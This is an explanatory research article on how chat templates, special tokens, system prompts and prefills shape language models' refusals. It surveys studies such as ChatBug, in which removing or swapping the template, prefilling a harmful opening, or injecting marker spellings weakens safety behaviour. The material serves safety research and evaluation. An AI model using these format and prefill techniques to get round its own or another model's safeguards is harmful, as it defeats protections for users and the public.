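# Chat templates, role markers and system prompts in locally run language models: how far safety behaviour depends on the conversation format

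## How a conversation becomes a single string of tokens

A chat model is a language model that developers have trained to answer messages. A conversation that looks like an exchange between two parties on screen reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, or text fragments. Fixed markers in the sequence show where each message begins and ends and who sent it. The chat template is the rule that turns a list of messages into this sequence. Templates differ between models, and developers train each chat model on its own template.

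Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon, using conversations written in the model's template. But someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine) writes the whole sequence, and can leave out the markers, replace them, or change the instructions that come before the first message. Refusals might depend on the content of a request, in which case the format should make little difference, or on the format, so that a missing marker is enough to lose them, or on both. *Format dependence* is the degree to which refusals weaken when the conversation format differs from the one in training, and the central question is how large it is. The answer matters because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities,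 reported in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and a space usually belongs to the word that follows it. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model: "is" with its leading space has the number 318, "the" with its leading space has 262, and "Tokenization" takes two tokens. The cuts can seem arbitrary to a reader. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps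 "127" as one token but splits "677" into two.

Byte-pair encoding, the usual method for building a tokenizer's vocabulary, starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through a toy case with the string aaabdaaabac. Merging "aa" into Z gives ZabdZabac, merging "ab" into Y gives ZYdZYac, and merging "ZY" into X gives XdXac. These merges shorten the string from eleven symbols to five and expand the vocabulary from four entries to seven. Real vocabularies are much larger. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of a model series from Alibaba, reports 151,643 tokens produced this way and gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters of English text per token. Since the single bytes stay in the vocabulary, the tokenizer can encode any text, including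 text that looks like a marker.

The model only predicts the next token. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, it computes a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This loop ends when the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop formally. The loop uses tokens the model produced and tokens somebody supplied in the same way, as context for the next prediction.

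### From base model to assistant

In the first of two broad training phases, developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. If the input is only "What is the capital of France?", the continuation may be the answer, but it may just as well be another quiz question, because lists of questions are common in ordinary text.

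The second phase, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example conversations, and then typically on judgements about which of several responses people prefer. According to Jiang and colleagues, the training data in this phase consists of conversations in a chat template, whereas pre-training uses no such structure. The model also acquires most of its tendency to refuse during post-training, so it learns to refuse from text that contains the template's markers.

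An assistant is still a program that continues token sequences, as Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, its documentation for a widely used software library. The format is a convention that the base model learns through further training, and a different convention would have worked equally well. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two assistants that different teams built from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct expects each user message between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B expects a marker for the speaker before every message. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform "drastically worse" with the wrong markers. That warning is about general quality and does not establish whether refusals suffer more than other behaviour, less, or about the same.

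### One question, step by step

ChatML (Chat Markup Language) is a format from OpenAI that other developers, including Qwen, have adopted. It is a convenient example because it has few parts.

A conversation starts as a list of messages. Each message has a role, which identifies the sender, and content, which is the text. The common roles are *user*, *assistant* and *system*, and models that can call outside programs also have a *tool* role for the results. If a user's first message is "What is the capital of France?", the list has a single entry with the role "user" and that question as its content.

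The template then writes this list out as a string. For each message it writes a marker that opens a turn, the name of the role, a line break, the text of the message, and a marker that closes the turn. When it has reached the end of the list it opens one more turn, writes the role name "assistant", and stops there. Jiang and colleagues write the result as

x = b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂

where the plus sign means that one piece follows another. Here b is the marker that opens a turn, r₁ the user role, m the message, e the marker that closes a turn, and r₂ the assistant role. The tokenizer turns each piece into tokens as follows.

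| Piece | Content in the example | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| b | marker that opens a turn | 1 special token |
| r₁ | the word "user" and a line break | 2 ordinary tokens |
| m | What is the capital of France? | 7 ordinary tokens: six words and the question mark |
| e | marker that closes a turn, then a line break | 1 special token, 1 ordinary token |
| b | marker that opens a turn | 1 special token |
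| r₂ | the word "assistant" and a line break | 2 ordinary tokens |

Assuming each of these common words is a single token, as is normal for English, there are fifteen tokens, seven of them from the question. So when a request is short, more than half of what the model receives is formatting.

The model starts writing directly after r₂. Training has made the opening of an answer far more probable there than anything else, so the model continues with something like "The capital of France is Paris." When the model then produces the closing marker e, the software stops generation. If the user asks a follow-up question, the software adds the answer and the new question to the list and rebuilds the whole string.

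The last two pieces, b and r₂, stand between the user's message and the reply and form the *assistant header*. Hugging Face notes that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering, for instance by adding another question about Spain. Not every format has such a header. In Mistral's, the reply immediately follows the marker that closes the user's message.

Whoever builds the string can also add the opening words of the reply after the header, called a *prefill*. If the string ends with "The capital of France is", the model will supply the name of the city. Hugging Face gives an everyday example in which the programmer supplies the first characters of a structured data record so that the model fills in the record instead of chatting about it.

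A *system prompt* is a set of instructions, such as "Answer in one short sentence", placed before the first user message. It normally comes from the developer of an application or the person who runs the model. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, describes it as a way to prime the model with context or instructions. In the string, it is another turn with the same two markers and the role name "system". Some templates insert a standard system prompt when the message list contains none, but Qwen's have not done so since the Qwen3 generation. The system prompt's tokens are part of the same sequence as everything else, and any priority it has over the user's message comes from training. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual aim of this training as an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's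 instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool's output.

### Why typed markers must not become real ones

The two markers in the example are *special tokens*, vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure and add by hand, separately from those produced by byte-pair encoding. Qwen's documentation lists three special tokens, one to open a turn, one to close a turn, and one to mark the end of a document in the training data. It gives a total vocabulary of 151,646, of which 151,643 tokens come from byte-pair encoding. In ChatML, the role names "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words that act as *role markers* only because they come right after the token that opens a turn.

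Every special token has a readable spelling, a short run of letters and punctuation, so that programmers can write templates as text. Anyone can type the same characters into a message, for example when asking why a line of code prints the end-of-document marker. A tokenizer that handles this properly splits the typed characters into several ordinary tokens, as it would any other unusual string, so the real special token can enter the sequence only through the template. Edelman and colleagues point out that one can then establish who sent a given passage with complete reliability by going back to the nearest special token that opens a turn and reading the role name after it.

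If the software does not split the typed characters, that guarantee no longer holds. The spelling inside the message becomes a real special token, and the message breaks at that point. Suppose a user asks about the capital of France and pastes in a tutorial on chat formats. The user's turn ends where the tutorial prints an example of a closing marker, and a new turn that nobody sent begins where it prints an opening marker and a role name. The model treats the text that follows as coming from that role, and the result is a confused answer. Karpathy and Turgutlu mention a related symptom, in which a model abruptly halts at the spelling of the end-of-document marker. It is worse if the author of the pasted text planned the break. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, repeats Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text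 from a form field reaches the database as a command. Both flaws arise because data and structure share one string and the software fails to keep them apart.

Some tokenizers raise an error when ordinary text contains the spelling of a special token, and leave the programmer to decide how to handle it. Others are more permissive. The update *refactor tokenization and update readme* changed the example code in the repository of Qwen-7B-Chat, an early chat model, and the code now carries a note that protection against this kind of injection is off by default. A careful operator therefore has to check that the tokenizer splits such text correctly. Even when it does, text that merely imitates special tokens can still mislead a model about who is speaking.

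### Who writes the string

In a hosted service, the provider's software applies the template, splits any markers the user types and decides whether to add a system prompt at the start. It can also filter requests before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, note that anyone who runs an open-weight model locally can disable such filters, so protection depends mainly on the model's training.

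People who run models locally usually do not have to write templates by hand. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a format called harmony, but OpenAI (2025) tells users that they need not concern themselves with it if they use a provider or standard software, which does the formatting for them. Only those who build their own software have to produce the format themselves. Departures from a model's format can also be accidental. Hugging Face warns of a common mistake in which the tokenizer adds special tokens that the template has already inserted. Format dependence therefore matters even where nobody intends harm, since a model whose refusals depended on exact formatting could lose some of them through a programming error.

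Three kinds of actor can influence the string, and they differ in what they control. The *operator* runs the model and writes the entire input, so they can omit the template, use another model's, rewrite or delete the system prompt, and supply a prefill.

A *third party* is someone whose text enters the conversation but who has no control over the string, such as the author of a web page that the model retrieves or the sender of an email that it summarises. If the software splits typed markers correctly, this text stays inside the message where the template puts it. However, Qwen3's template puts tool results in a turn with the role name "user", so only a pair of additional tags distinguishes a retrieved web page from what the user typed.

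A *distributor* publishes a copy of a model for others to download. Chat models come with their templates, as Hugging Face explains, and standard software applies whatever template it finds with the model. Operators therefore don't have to look up each model's format, but an altered template file affects everyone who downloads that copy, including operators who never open the file.

### How researchers score refusals

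In most experiments on format dependence, researchers send a model the same harmful requests in different formats and count its refusals or harmful responses. The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share that get a response scored as harmful, and researchers often use the term even when they only ask the question directly. Both rates depend on the scoring method, and two methods are common.

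The simpler method is to search each response for stock phrases of refusal, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". A response that contains none of them counts as harmful, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. The alternative is to have a second language model, called a judge model, rate whether each response is harmful. Jiang and colleagues report both measures for 520 harmful instructions, with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, as the judge. When they gave the models the instructions directly, with no change of format, the two methods nearly agreed for Mistral (24.0% by phrase matching and 22.9% by the judge) but differed for Google's Gemini Pro (10.2% by phrase matching and 2.1% by the judge, or about 53 responses against about 11).

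This kind of gap arises because a response can lack every phrase on the list and still be harmless, if it changes the subject, declines in unusual words or makes no sense. This is a particular problem for tests of the chat template, because a model that receives a request without the usual markers may continue the text with another question and never answer. Phrase matching would count that as a successful attack and overstate the loss of safety. It can also understate the loss when a response opens with an apology and then complies.

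Judge models avoid the crudest of these mistakes, but researchers still have to choose which judges to use and what counts as a success. Struppek and colleagues use two judges. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rates how far a response would help with the harmful request on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 or above counting as a success, and Qwen3Guard gives only a yes or a no. Their main results use the lower of the two ratings for each response, so a response counts as a success only if both judges find it harmful. A lower threshold or a single judge could have raised the figures but not lowered them.

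Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts allowed. In one of their measures, Struppek and colleagues count a request as a success if any of 115 attempts succeeds, and they allow 115 attempts in the comparison condition too. This is a reasonable way to represent a persistent attacker, and the comparison within their study is fair. But the resulting rate is not comparable with an attack success rate based on one attempt per request.

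## Why training on one format can tie refusals to that format

A chat model learns to refuse mostly from conversations in its template, so its training covers harmful requests in the template but not the same requests without it. How the model responds without the template depends on how it generalises from this training. Researchers have proposed several accounts of that generalisation, which have different implications for refusals outside the template.

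### Two rules that fit the same data

If every refusal example in post-training uses the chat template, a model could fit the examples by learning to refuse harmful content in any format, or only inside the template. Both rules give the right answer on every example, so the data do not determine which one the model learns.

A small calculation makes this concrete. It is an illustration and does not describe any real network. Let *harmful* be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let *template* be 1 when the template is present and 0 when it is missing. Then let

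refusal probability = sigmoid(a·harmful + c·harmful·template − 4)

where the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a probability. The weight a is the push towards refusal from harmful content alone, and c is the extra push when that content sits inside the template. Suppose training ends with a + c = 8.

| Weights | Harmful, with template | Harmful, without template | Harmless, with or without |
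|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, c = 0 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| a = 3.5, c = 4.5 | 98% | 38% | 2% |
| a = 0, c = 8 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

The training data determine only the sum of a and c. All three models would therefore get the same score on a safety test that uses the template, although one of them refuses almost nothing without the template. Another model's template might act as a partial cue. If its value were 0.5 (template = 0.5), the models in the three rows would refuse 98%, 85% and 50% of harmful requests.

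The split between a and c depends on where the weights start and how the training algorithm changes them, because the data do not determine it. In this example, gradient descent changes a and c by equal amounts, because all the harmful content in the training data is inside the template. If both weights start at zero, each ends at 4, and the model refuses 50% of harmful requests without the template. If pretraining has already raised a to 4, the remaining 4 is divided equally, a ends at 6, and the model refuses 88% of those requests. What the model learns before refusal training could therefore matter a great deal. Including a few refusal examples without the template would also help, because they constrain a directly.

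Edelman and colleagues make the same argument about how models work out who sent a message. A model can go by the special tokens, by a role name that merely appears to start a message, or by style, since short instructions usually come from users and structured data from tools. All these methods work almost perfectly on ordinary training conversations. Edelman and colleagues note that a very small network could implement the reliable method, but that training won't necessarily find it.

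### The same request in another structure

The template is one of many things that can change while a request keeps its meaning. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as having strong structural safety generalisation if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every input with the same meaning. To make this testable, the paper pairs equivalent inputs, such as an English request and its Welsh translation, and checks whether a model that responds safely to the first also responds safely to the second. The paper builds on the earlier idea of mismatched generalisation, in which safety fails on inputs that lie outside the safety training data but within the much broader range of pretraining data. A request without a template fits this description well, because most pretraining text has no template.

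Broomfield and colleagues varied the number of turns, the language and the use of images, but not the chat template, so their evidence on templates is indirect. They gave models from 2023 and 2024 harmful instructions, either in one message or split over several, and counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored any response above zero for harmful engagement. The average success rate was 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several. Yet for Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split over several messages, and 8.3% worked only in a single message. An average refusal rate can therefore stay almost constant across formats while the model fails on different requests in each, and tests of chat templates could miss this if they compare only averages.

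They also tried a defence in which the model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction, and the system refuses if the model refuses the rewritten version. On two kinds of image attack, this cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. This suggests that the model could recognise the harm once the request had a familiar structure. However, the rewriting step also asks the model to state the request's core intent, so some of the gain may come from making that intent clearer.

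### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that post-training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. In reply to 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a chat version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

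Qi and colleagues tested these openings on the corresponding base models, which had no refusal training, by starting the models' replies with them. They counted a response as harmful only if GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave it the highest harmfulness score. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions without a supplied opening, 16.4% when its reply began with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer opening reduced the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can continue a refusal once it has begun, so post-training can make a model appear safe just by making these openings likely.

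They then measured whether post-training had in fact taken this shortcut. They paired each instruction with a harmful answer from a model whose safeguards they had removed. At each position k in the answer, they gave the chat model and its base model the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the two models' probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

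D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the chat model and the base model give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. With only two possible tokens, D is 1.76 if the chat model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model the reverse, but only 0.005 if the split is 55/45 against 50/50. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

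Qi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of training examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. People who write example replies do not normally write them this way. When training instead rewards the model's own replies, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering the first factor alone. A prefill bypasses that factor by supplying the first tokens directly. With five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat was 42.1%, and with forty it was 57.0%.

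Later work has mostly accepted the finding and tried to explain it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that a base model already predicts the later words of a refusal confidently, so training has little to correct there. They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is below C√(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how strongly the parameters affect the model's scores. This bound is 0.14C for ε = 0.01 but C for ε = 0.5, and the probabilities they measured in later positions were only around 0.5. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead proposes that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence every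 later prediction.

Other results show that the depth varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 under the baseline method and 9.0 under a staged schedule. If these are natural logarithms, even 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so the baseline's effect extended well past the opening words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, and the divergence peaks around that decision instead of at the first token. Qi and colleagues had already deepened the effect by training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. Still, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls genuinely deep alignment an open challenge.

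The first tokens of a reply normally come right after the assistant header, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) links refusals to that header. The researchers supplied long openings of harmful answers and searched the continuations for refusal phrases. With 100 tokens supplied, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. When they inserted the assistant header again in the middle of the reply, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. They conclude that refusal training has concentrated its effect in the header's tokens, which come directly before the refusal in every such training example. But a new header also starts a new turn, so the model may simply be responding afresh to a conversation that now contains harmful text. Under either explanation, the header affects whether the model refuses, and a model that never receives one might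 not refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

### The assistant as one character among many

Another account starts from the base model, which has to predict what many different people would write in order to predict stories, interviews and forum threads. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that post-training selects and refines one such character, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier writers. On this view, tendencies such as refusing harmful requests belong to the character, and the template indicates that this character speaks next.

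Without the template, the text may have no Assistant in it. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting. The model treated the words as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's technical data instead of writing a poem. The words no longer had the function they have in a chat, so it is debatable whether removing the template preserves meaning in the sense of Broomfield and colleagues. A model could treat a harmful request the same way, and the refusal rate would then fall without a matching rise in harmful answers.

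The character account also explains why a prefill works. If the Assistant appears to have begun complying, the most likely continuation is that it keeps complying. Under this account, the exact tokens should matter less than whether the model can recognise that an AI assistant is answering a user, so refusals should survive a switch to another model's template as long as its markers still make that clear.

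Marks and colleagues report observations that do not fit a strict version of this view. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished list of instructions for producing a biological weapon, without any chat formatting, it always changed the subject. In another test, a human's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the model had to continue the message with the result. In the example they print, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So post-training had changed what the model wrote even where the Assistant was not speaking. These are informal observations on one developer's models, and the first concerns an extreme kind of harm, so they do not show that ordinary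 refusals also persist without the chat format.

### Refusals that begin in pretraining

A rival prediction is that refusals generalise well beyond the template, because the base model already associates harmful requests with refusal. People decline such requests in ordinary text, and recent pretraining data also contain material about earlier chatbots, which Marks and colleagues think influences how current assistants behave. Post-training would then strengthen this existing association, which corresponds to the head start for *a* in the toy calculation.

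The base-model results of Qi and colleagues support part of this prediction. Their models could continue a refusal when given its opening words, but without them they still gave harmful responses to most of the instructions. The prediction also requires models to be likely to start a refusal. It may hold better for newer models, whose pretraining data can include many more examples of chatbots refusing.

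### What each account expects

The accounts agree about a harmful request in an intact template, so only a change of format can separate them.

| Account | Template missing | Another model's template | Template intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule that includes the template | Most refusals disappear | Losses grow with the difference between the templates | Refusal |
| Shallow alignment, with the header as trigger | Refusals weaken, because nothing prompts the usual opening words | Refusals survive if the new header prompts the same opening | Refusal, unless someone supplies the opening of the reply |
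| Assistant as a character | Fewer refusals, but also fewer answers, as the model often continues some other kind of text | Refusals mostly survive if an assistant is recognisably speaking | Refusal, unless a prefill shows the Assistant complying |
| Association from pretraining | Most refusals survive | Most refusals survive | Refusal |

These accounts can all be partly true of the same model. For example, pretraining could create a weak association between harmful content and refusal, and post-training could add a stronger one that depends on the header. Removing the template would then weaken refusals but not eliminate them, and the size of the effect would vary by model and kind of request.

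## Tests that omit, replace or continue the chat template

An experiment can compare these accounts by keeping the request fixed and changing only the format around it. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 and named the weakness they found ChatBug. Theirs is the main controlled comparison because it tests both a missing template and one borrowed from another model, and scores every response in two ways.

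### The ChatBug experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters (Mistral, Vicuna, and Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3) on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful instructions. As a baseline, they sent each instruction in the model's own template. They then removed every control token, including the role names and the markers around them. If the instruction were a question about the capital of France, the model would receive only the question's seven tokens, with no sign of who wrote it or that a reply should follow.

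Two further conditions replaced the template, one with ChatML and the other with Vicuna's template. Vicuna's is much simpler and puts "USER:" before the question and "ASSISTANT:" after it.

Some of these conditions were tested on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, because Microsoft's cloud service let customers write the whole input string, as an operator does with a local model. The interfaces for Claude and Gemini did not allow this.

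Each cell in the table gives two attack success rates, the first measured by phrase matching and the second by the judge model, Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Own template | No template | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | (own template) |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% | 10.8% / 4.6% |
| Llama-2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
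| Llama-3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.3% / 0.2% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | (own template) | 86.2% / 77.7% |

With 520 requests per cell, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about six percentage points, so most of the differences in the table are too large to be noise.

### Requests with no markers

All five models refused less often without their templates. The judge counted 260 harmful responses from Llama-3 and 66 from Llama-2, up from none for either model with its template. Which open-weight model changed most depends on the scoring method. Vicuna had the largest rise under phrase matching, at 85 points compared with 64 for Llama-3, but Llama-3 had the largest rise under the judge's scoring, at 50 points compared with 37 for Vicuna.

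Phrase matching is more informative about refusals than about harm, because a response without a stock refusal could be almost anything. By this measure, Llama-2 still refused about 83% of the requests when it received bare text, Llama-3 and Mistral about 35%, and Vicuna about 9%. A model that had learned to refuse only inside its template would have refused almost none. In terms of the earlier toy calculation, harmful content by itself has a large weight in Llama-2 and a very small one in Vicuna.

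Vicuna and Llama-2 share a base model and vocabulary, so Jiang and colleagues cite them as evidence that tokenization does not explain the results. Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, as the title of *Base LLMs refuse too* indicates, but without a template Vicuna refused far less than Llama-2. Most of the difference between them must therefore come from post-training. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues restored nearly all of Vicuna's refusals by training it further on requests in altered formats, though this somewhat reduced its general quality.

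Jiang and colleagues also removed the template from requests to Llama-2 that an automated tool, GPTFuzzer, had disguised. With the template, the disguised requests succeeded 9.0% of the time by phrase matching and 7.3% by the judge. Without it, they succeeded 99.2% and 83.3% of the time. Removing the template or disguising the requests had little effect alone, so a test that uses only plain requests can make a model look less dependent on its format than it is.

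Jiang and colleagues also compared the probability the model gave to the opening of a harmful answer, up to ten tokens long, with and without the template. Removing the template made this opening about 10¹⁰ times more probable, averaged over 50 instructions. This figure can exaggerate the practical effect because the starting probability can be tiny. A rise from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁴ is a factor of 10¹⁰, but the model is still unlikely to produce that exact wording. A few extreme cases can also dominate an average of ratios. The measure confirms the direction of the change, but the rates in the table are a better guide to its size.

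### Another model's markers

Llama-3 gave harmful responses to half of the requests without a template, but to almost none when ChatML or Vicuna's template replaced its own. Llama-2 also kept nearly all of its refusals with these replacements. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety training in one template transfers to others.

The transfer is more surprising because ChatML's markers are special tokens only for models that use ChatML. Jiang and colleagues found that the tokenizers of all four open-weight models split the markers into several ordinary tokens. Llama-3 therefore received text that looked like a conversation but had none of the turn markers from its own post-training, yet the judge rated only one of its 520 responses harmful.

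For some models, a recognisable dialogue format seems to matter more than the exact format. The character account predicts this, since either borrowed template makes clear that an assistant is about to answer a user. But the account based on the assistant header predicts it too, because both templates end by naming the assistant. Separating the two accounts would require a format that makes the dialogue clear without a label directly before the reply.

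Mistral is a partial example of this. Its own template has no assistant header, and it gave fewer harmful responses under the borrowed templates. The judge rated 22.9% of its responses harmful under its own template, compared with 9.0% and 4.6% under the borrowed ones. The added header may have made refusals more likely, or the unfamiliar format may have made Mistral less helpful in general. Counting its refusals of harmless requests under each template would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment used only harmful requests.

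The results for Vicuna and GPT-3.5 do not fit the generous reading. When Vicuna received ChatML instead of no template, the share of responses that phrase matching counted as non-refusals fell from 90.6% to 52.3%, but the share the judge rated harmful fell only from 40.4% to 37.9%. ChatML seems to have mainly reduced the number of responses that were neither refusals nor harmful. For GPT-3.5, Vicuna's plain labels were no better than no template by either measure.

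Three of the five models thus kept their refusals in a borrowed template, and the other two lost many or most of them. The template alone cannot explain this, because Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 received the same plain labels and responded in opposite ways. The difference must lie in the models, probably in what each learned to treat as a conversation during post-training.

### Responses that are neither refusals nor help

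Without a template, about 471 of Vicuna's 520 responses contained no stock refusal, but the judge rated only 210 harmful. At least 261 responses, half of the total, therefore passed the phrase test even though the judge did not rate them harmful.

Many of these outputs may simply continue the request, for example with another instruction, a heading or a comment from an imagined reader. For someone worried about misuse, such a continuation is very different from a harmful answer.

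When the responses are readable answers, phrase matching can miss harmful ones. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, labelled 520 responses by hand, each produced under a different altered template. Ordinary phrase matching missed 22% of the harmful responses and wrongly counted 11% of the others as harmful.

Using a judge model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because judges can fail badly when the template is missing. The clearest evidence comes from an appendix to *ASCII Attack* (2026), in which Gu, Dong and colleagues tried to measure how much the template contributed to the safety of Gemma 4 31B, a recent open-weight model from Google. They ran 640 prompts once with the template and once without it. Half of the prompts asked a harmful question directly, and half asked it in disguise.

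Without the template, most of the model's responses were degenerate, which Gu and colleagues defined as empty, shorter than 40 characters, or stuck in a loop of repeated characters or phrases. Removing the template raised the share of degenerate responses from 0.3% to 76.9% for the disguised requests and from 0.0% to 75.3% for the direct questions. These figures are lower bounds because the thresholds were set so that doubtful cases would count as normal text.

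The judges handled this output poorly, and they did not even agree on whether removing the template made the model more harmful or less.

| Judge | Harmful, with template | Harmful, without template | Degenerate share of the successes without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 7.0% | 15.8% | 86% |
| JailbreakBench judge | 25.6% | 13.4% | 59% |

The two rates are for the disguised requests, while the last column covers both halves of the sample. Llama Guard 3 rated 115 of the responses without a template as harmful, but 94 of those were degenerate text, mostly repetition. That leaves 21 readable responses rated harmful out of 640. Phrase matching performed even worse. It indicated a template effect of 52.5 points, three to six times any effect the judges found, because it looks for refusal phrases such as apologies, which repetitive text doesn't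 contain.

Gu and colleagues conclude that they cannot estimate the template's effect on harmful answers from their data. Discarding the degenerate responses afterwards would not fully fix the comparison, because the prompts that still produced readable text may differ from the rest. Gu and colleagues recommend screening out degenerate text before scoring. Tests of this kind should at least report how much of the output was degenerate.

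Jiang and colleagues did not separate out repetitive or meaningless responses in ChatBug, so Llama Guard 2 may have rated some of these as harmful in the tests without a template. Shen and colleagues print an example in which Llama-3, given a harmful question and no template, repeats a meaningless phrase. The 50.0% for Llama-3 and the 40.4% for Vicuna could therefore be too high. This problem is less of a concern for the borrowed-template rates that are close to zero, because mistaking nonsense for harm would have raised them.

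### Tests on newer models

The open-weight models in ChatBug date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since then. Shen and colleagues repeated ChatBug's template conditions on a wider range of models, as a baseline for their own attack. They used the same 520 requests and counted meaningless output as a failure. They scored the responses with an extended list of phrases, revised until it agreed with a judge model more than 90% of the time.

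They also measured how much each change of format reduced the model's general ability, using 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table gives the results for six of the smaller models.

| Model | Own template | No template | Two borrowed templates | Loss of accuracy without template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | under 3% | 28.9% | 1.0% and 4.0% | 1.2% |
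| DeepSeek 7B | 11.7% | 73.1% | 12.9% and 26.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | under 3% | 67.1% | 5.8% and 1.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | under 3% | 5.8% | 1.4% and 7.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | under 3% | 21.5% | 19.4% and 27.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | under 3% | 12.5% | 56.7% and 37.5% | 3.6% |

The two Llama models behaved much as they had in ChatBug. They refused less without a template but mostly still refused when given another model's template. DeepSeek 7B showed a similar but less complete pattern.

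Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the newest models in the table (both 2025), lost fewer refusals without a template than Llama-3 did. This might reflect better training, or pretraining data with more examples of chatbots refusing. It might also reflect the scoring. The test counts harmful answers, so a model that responds to bare text with nonsense gets a low attack success rate even though it hasn't refused anything.

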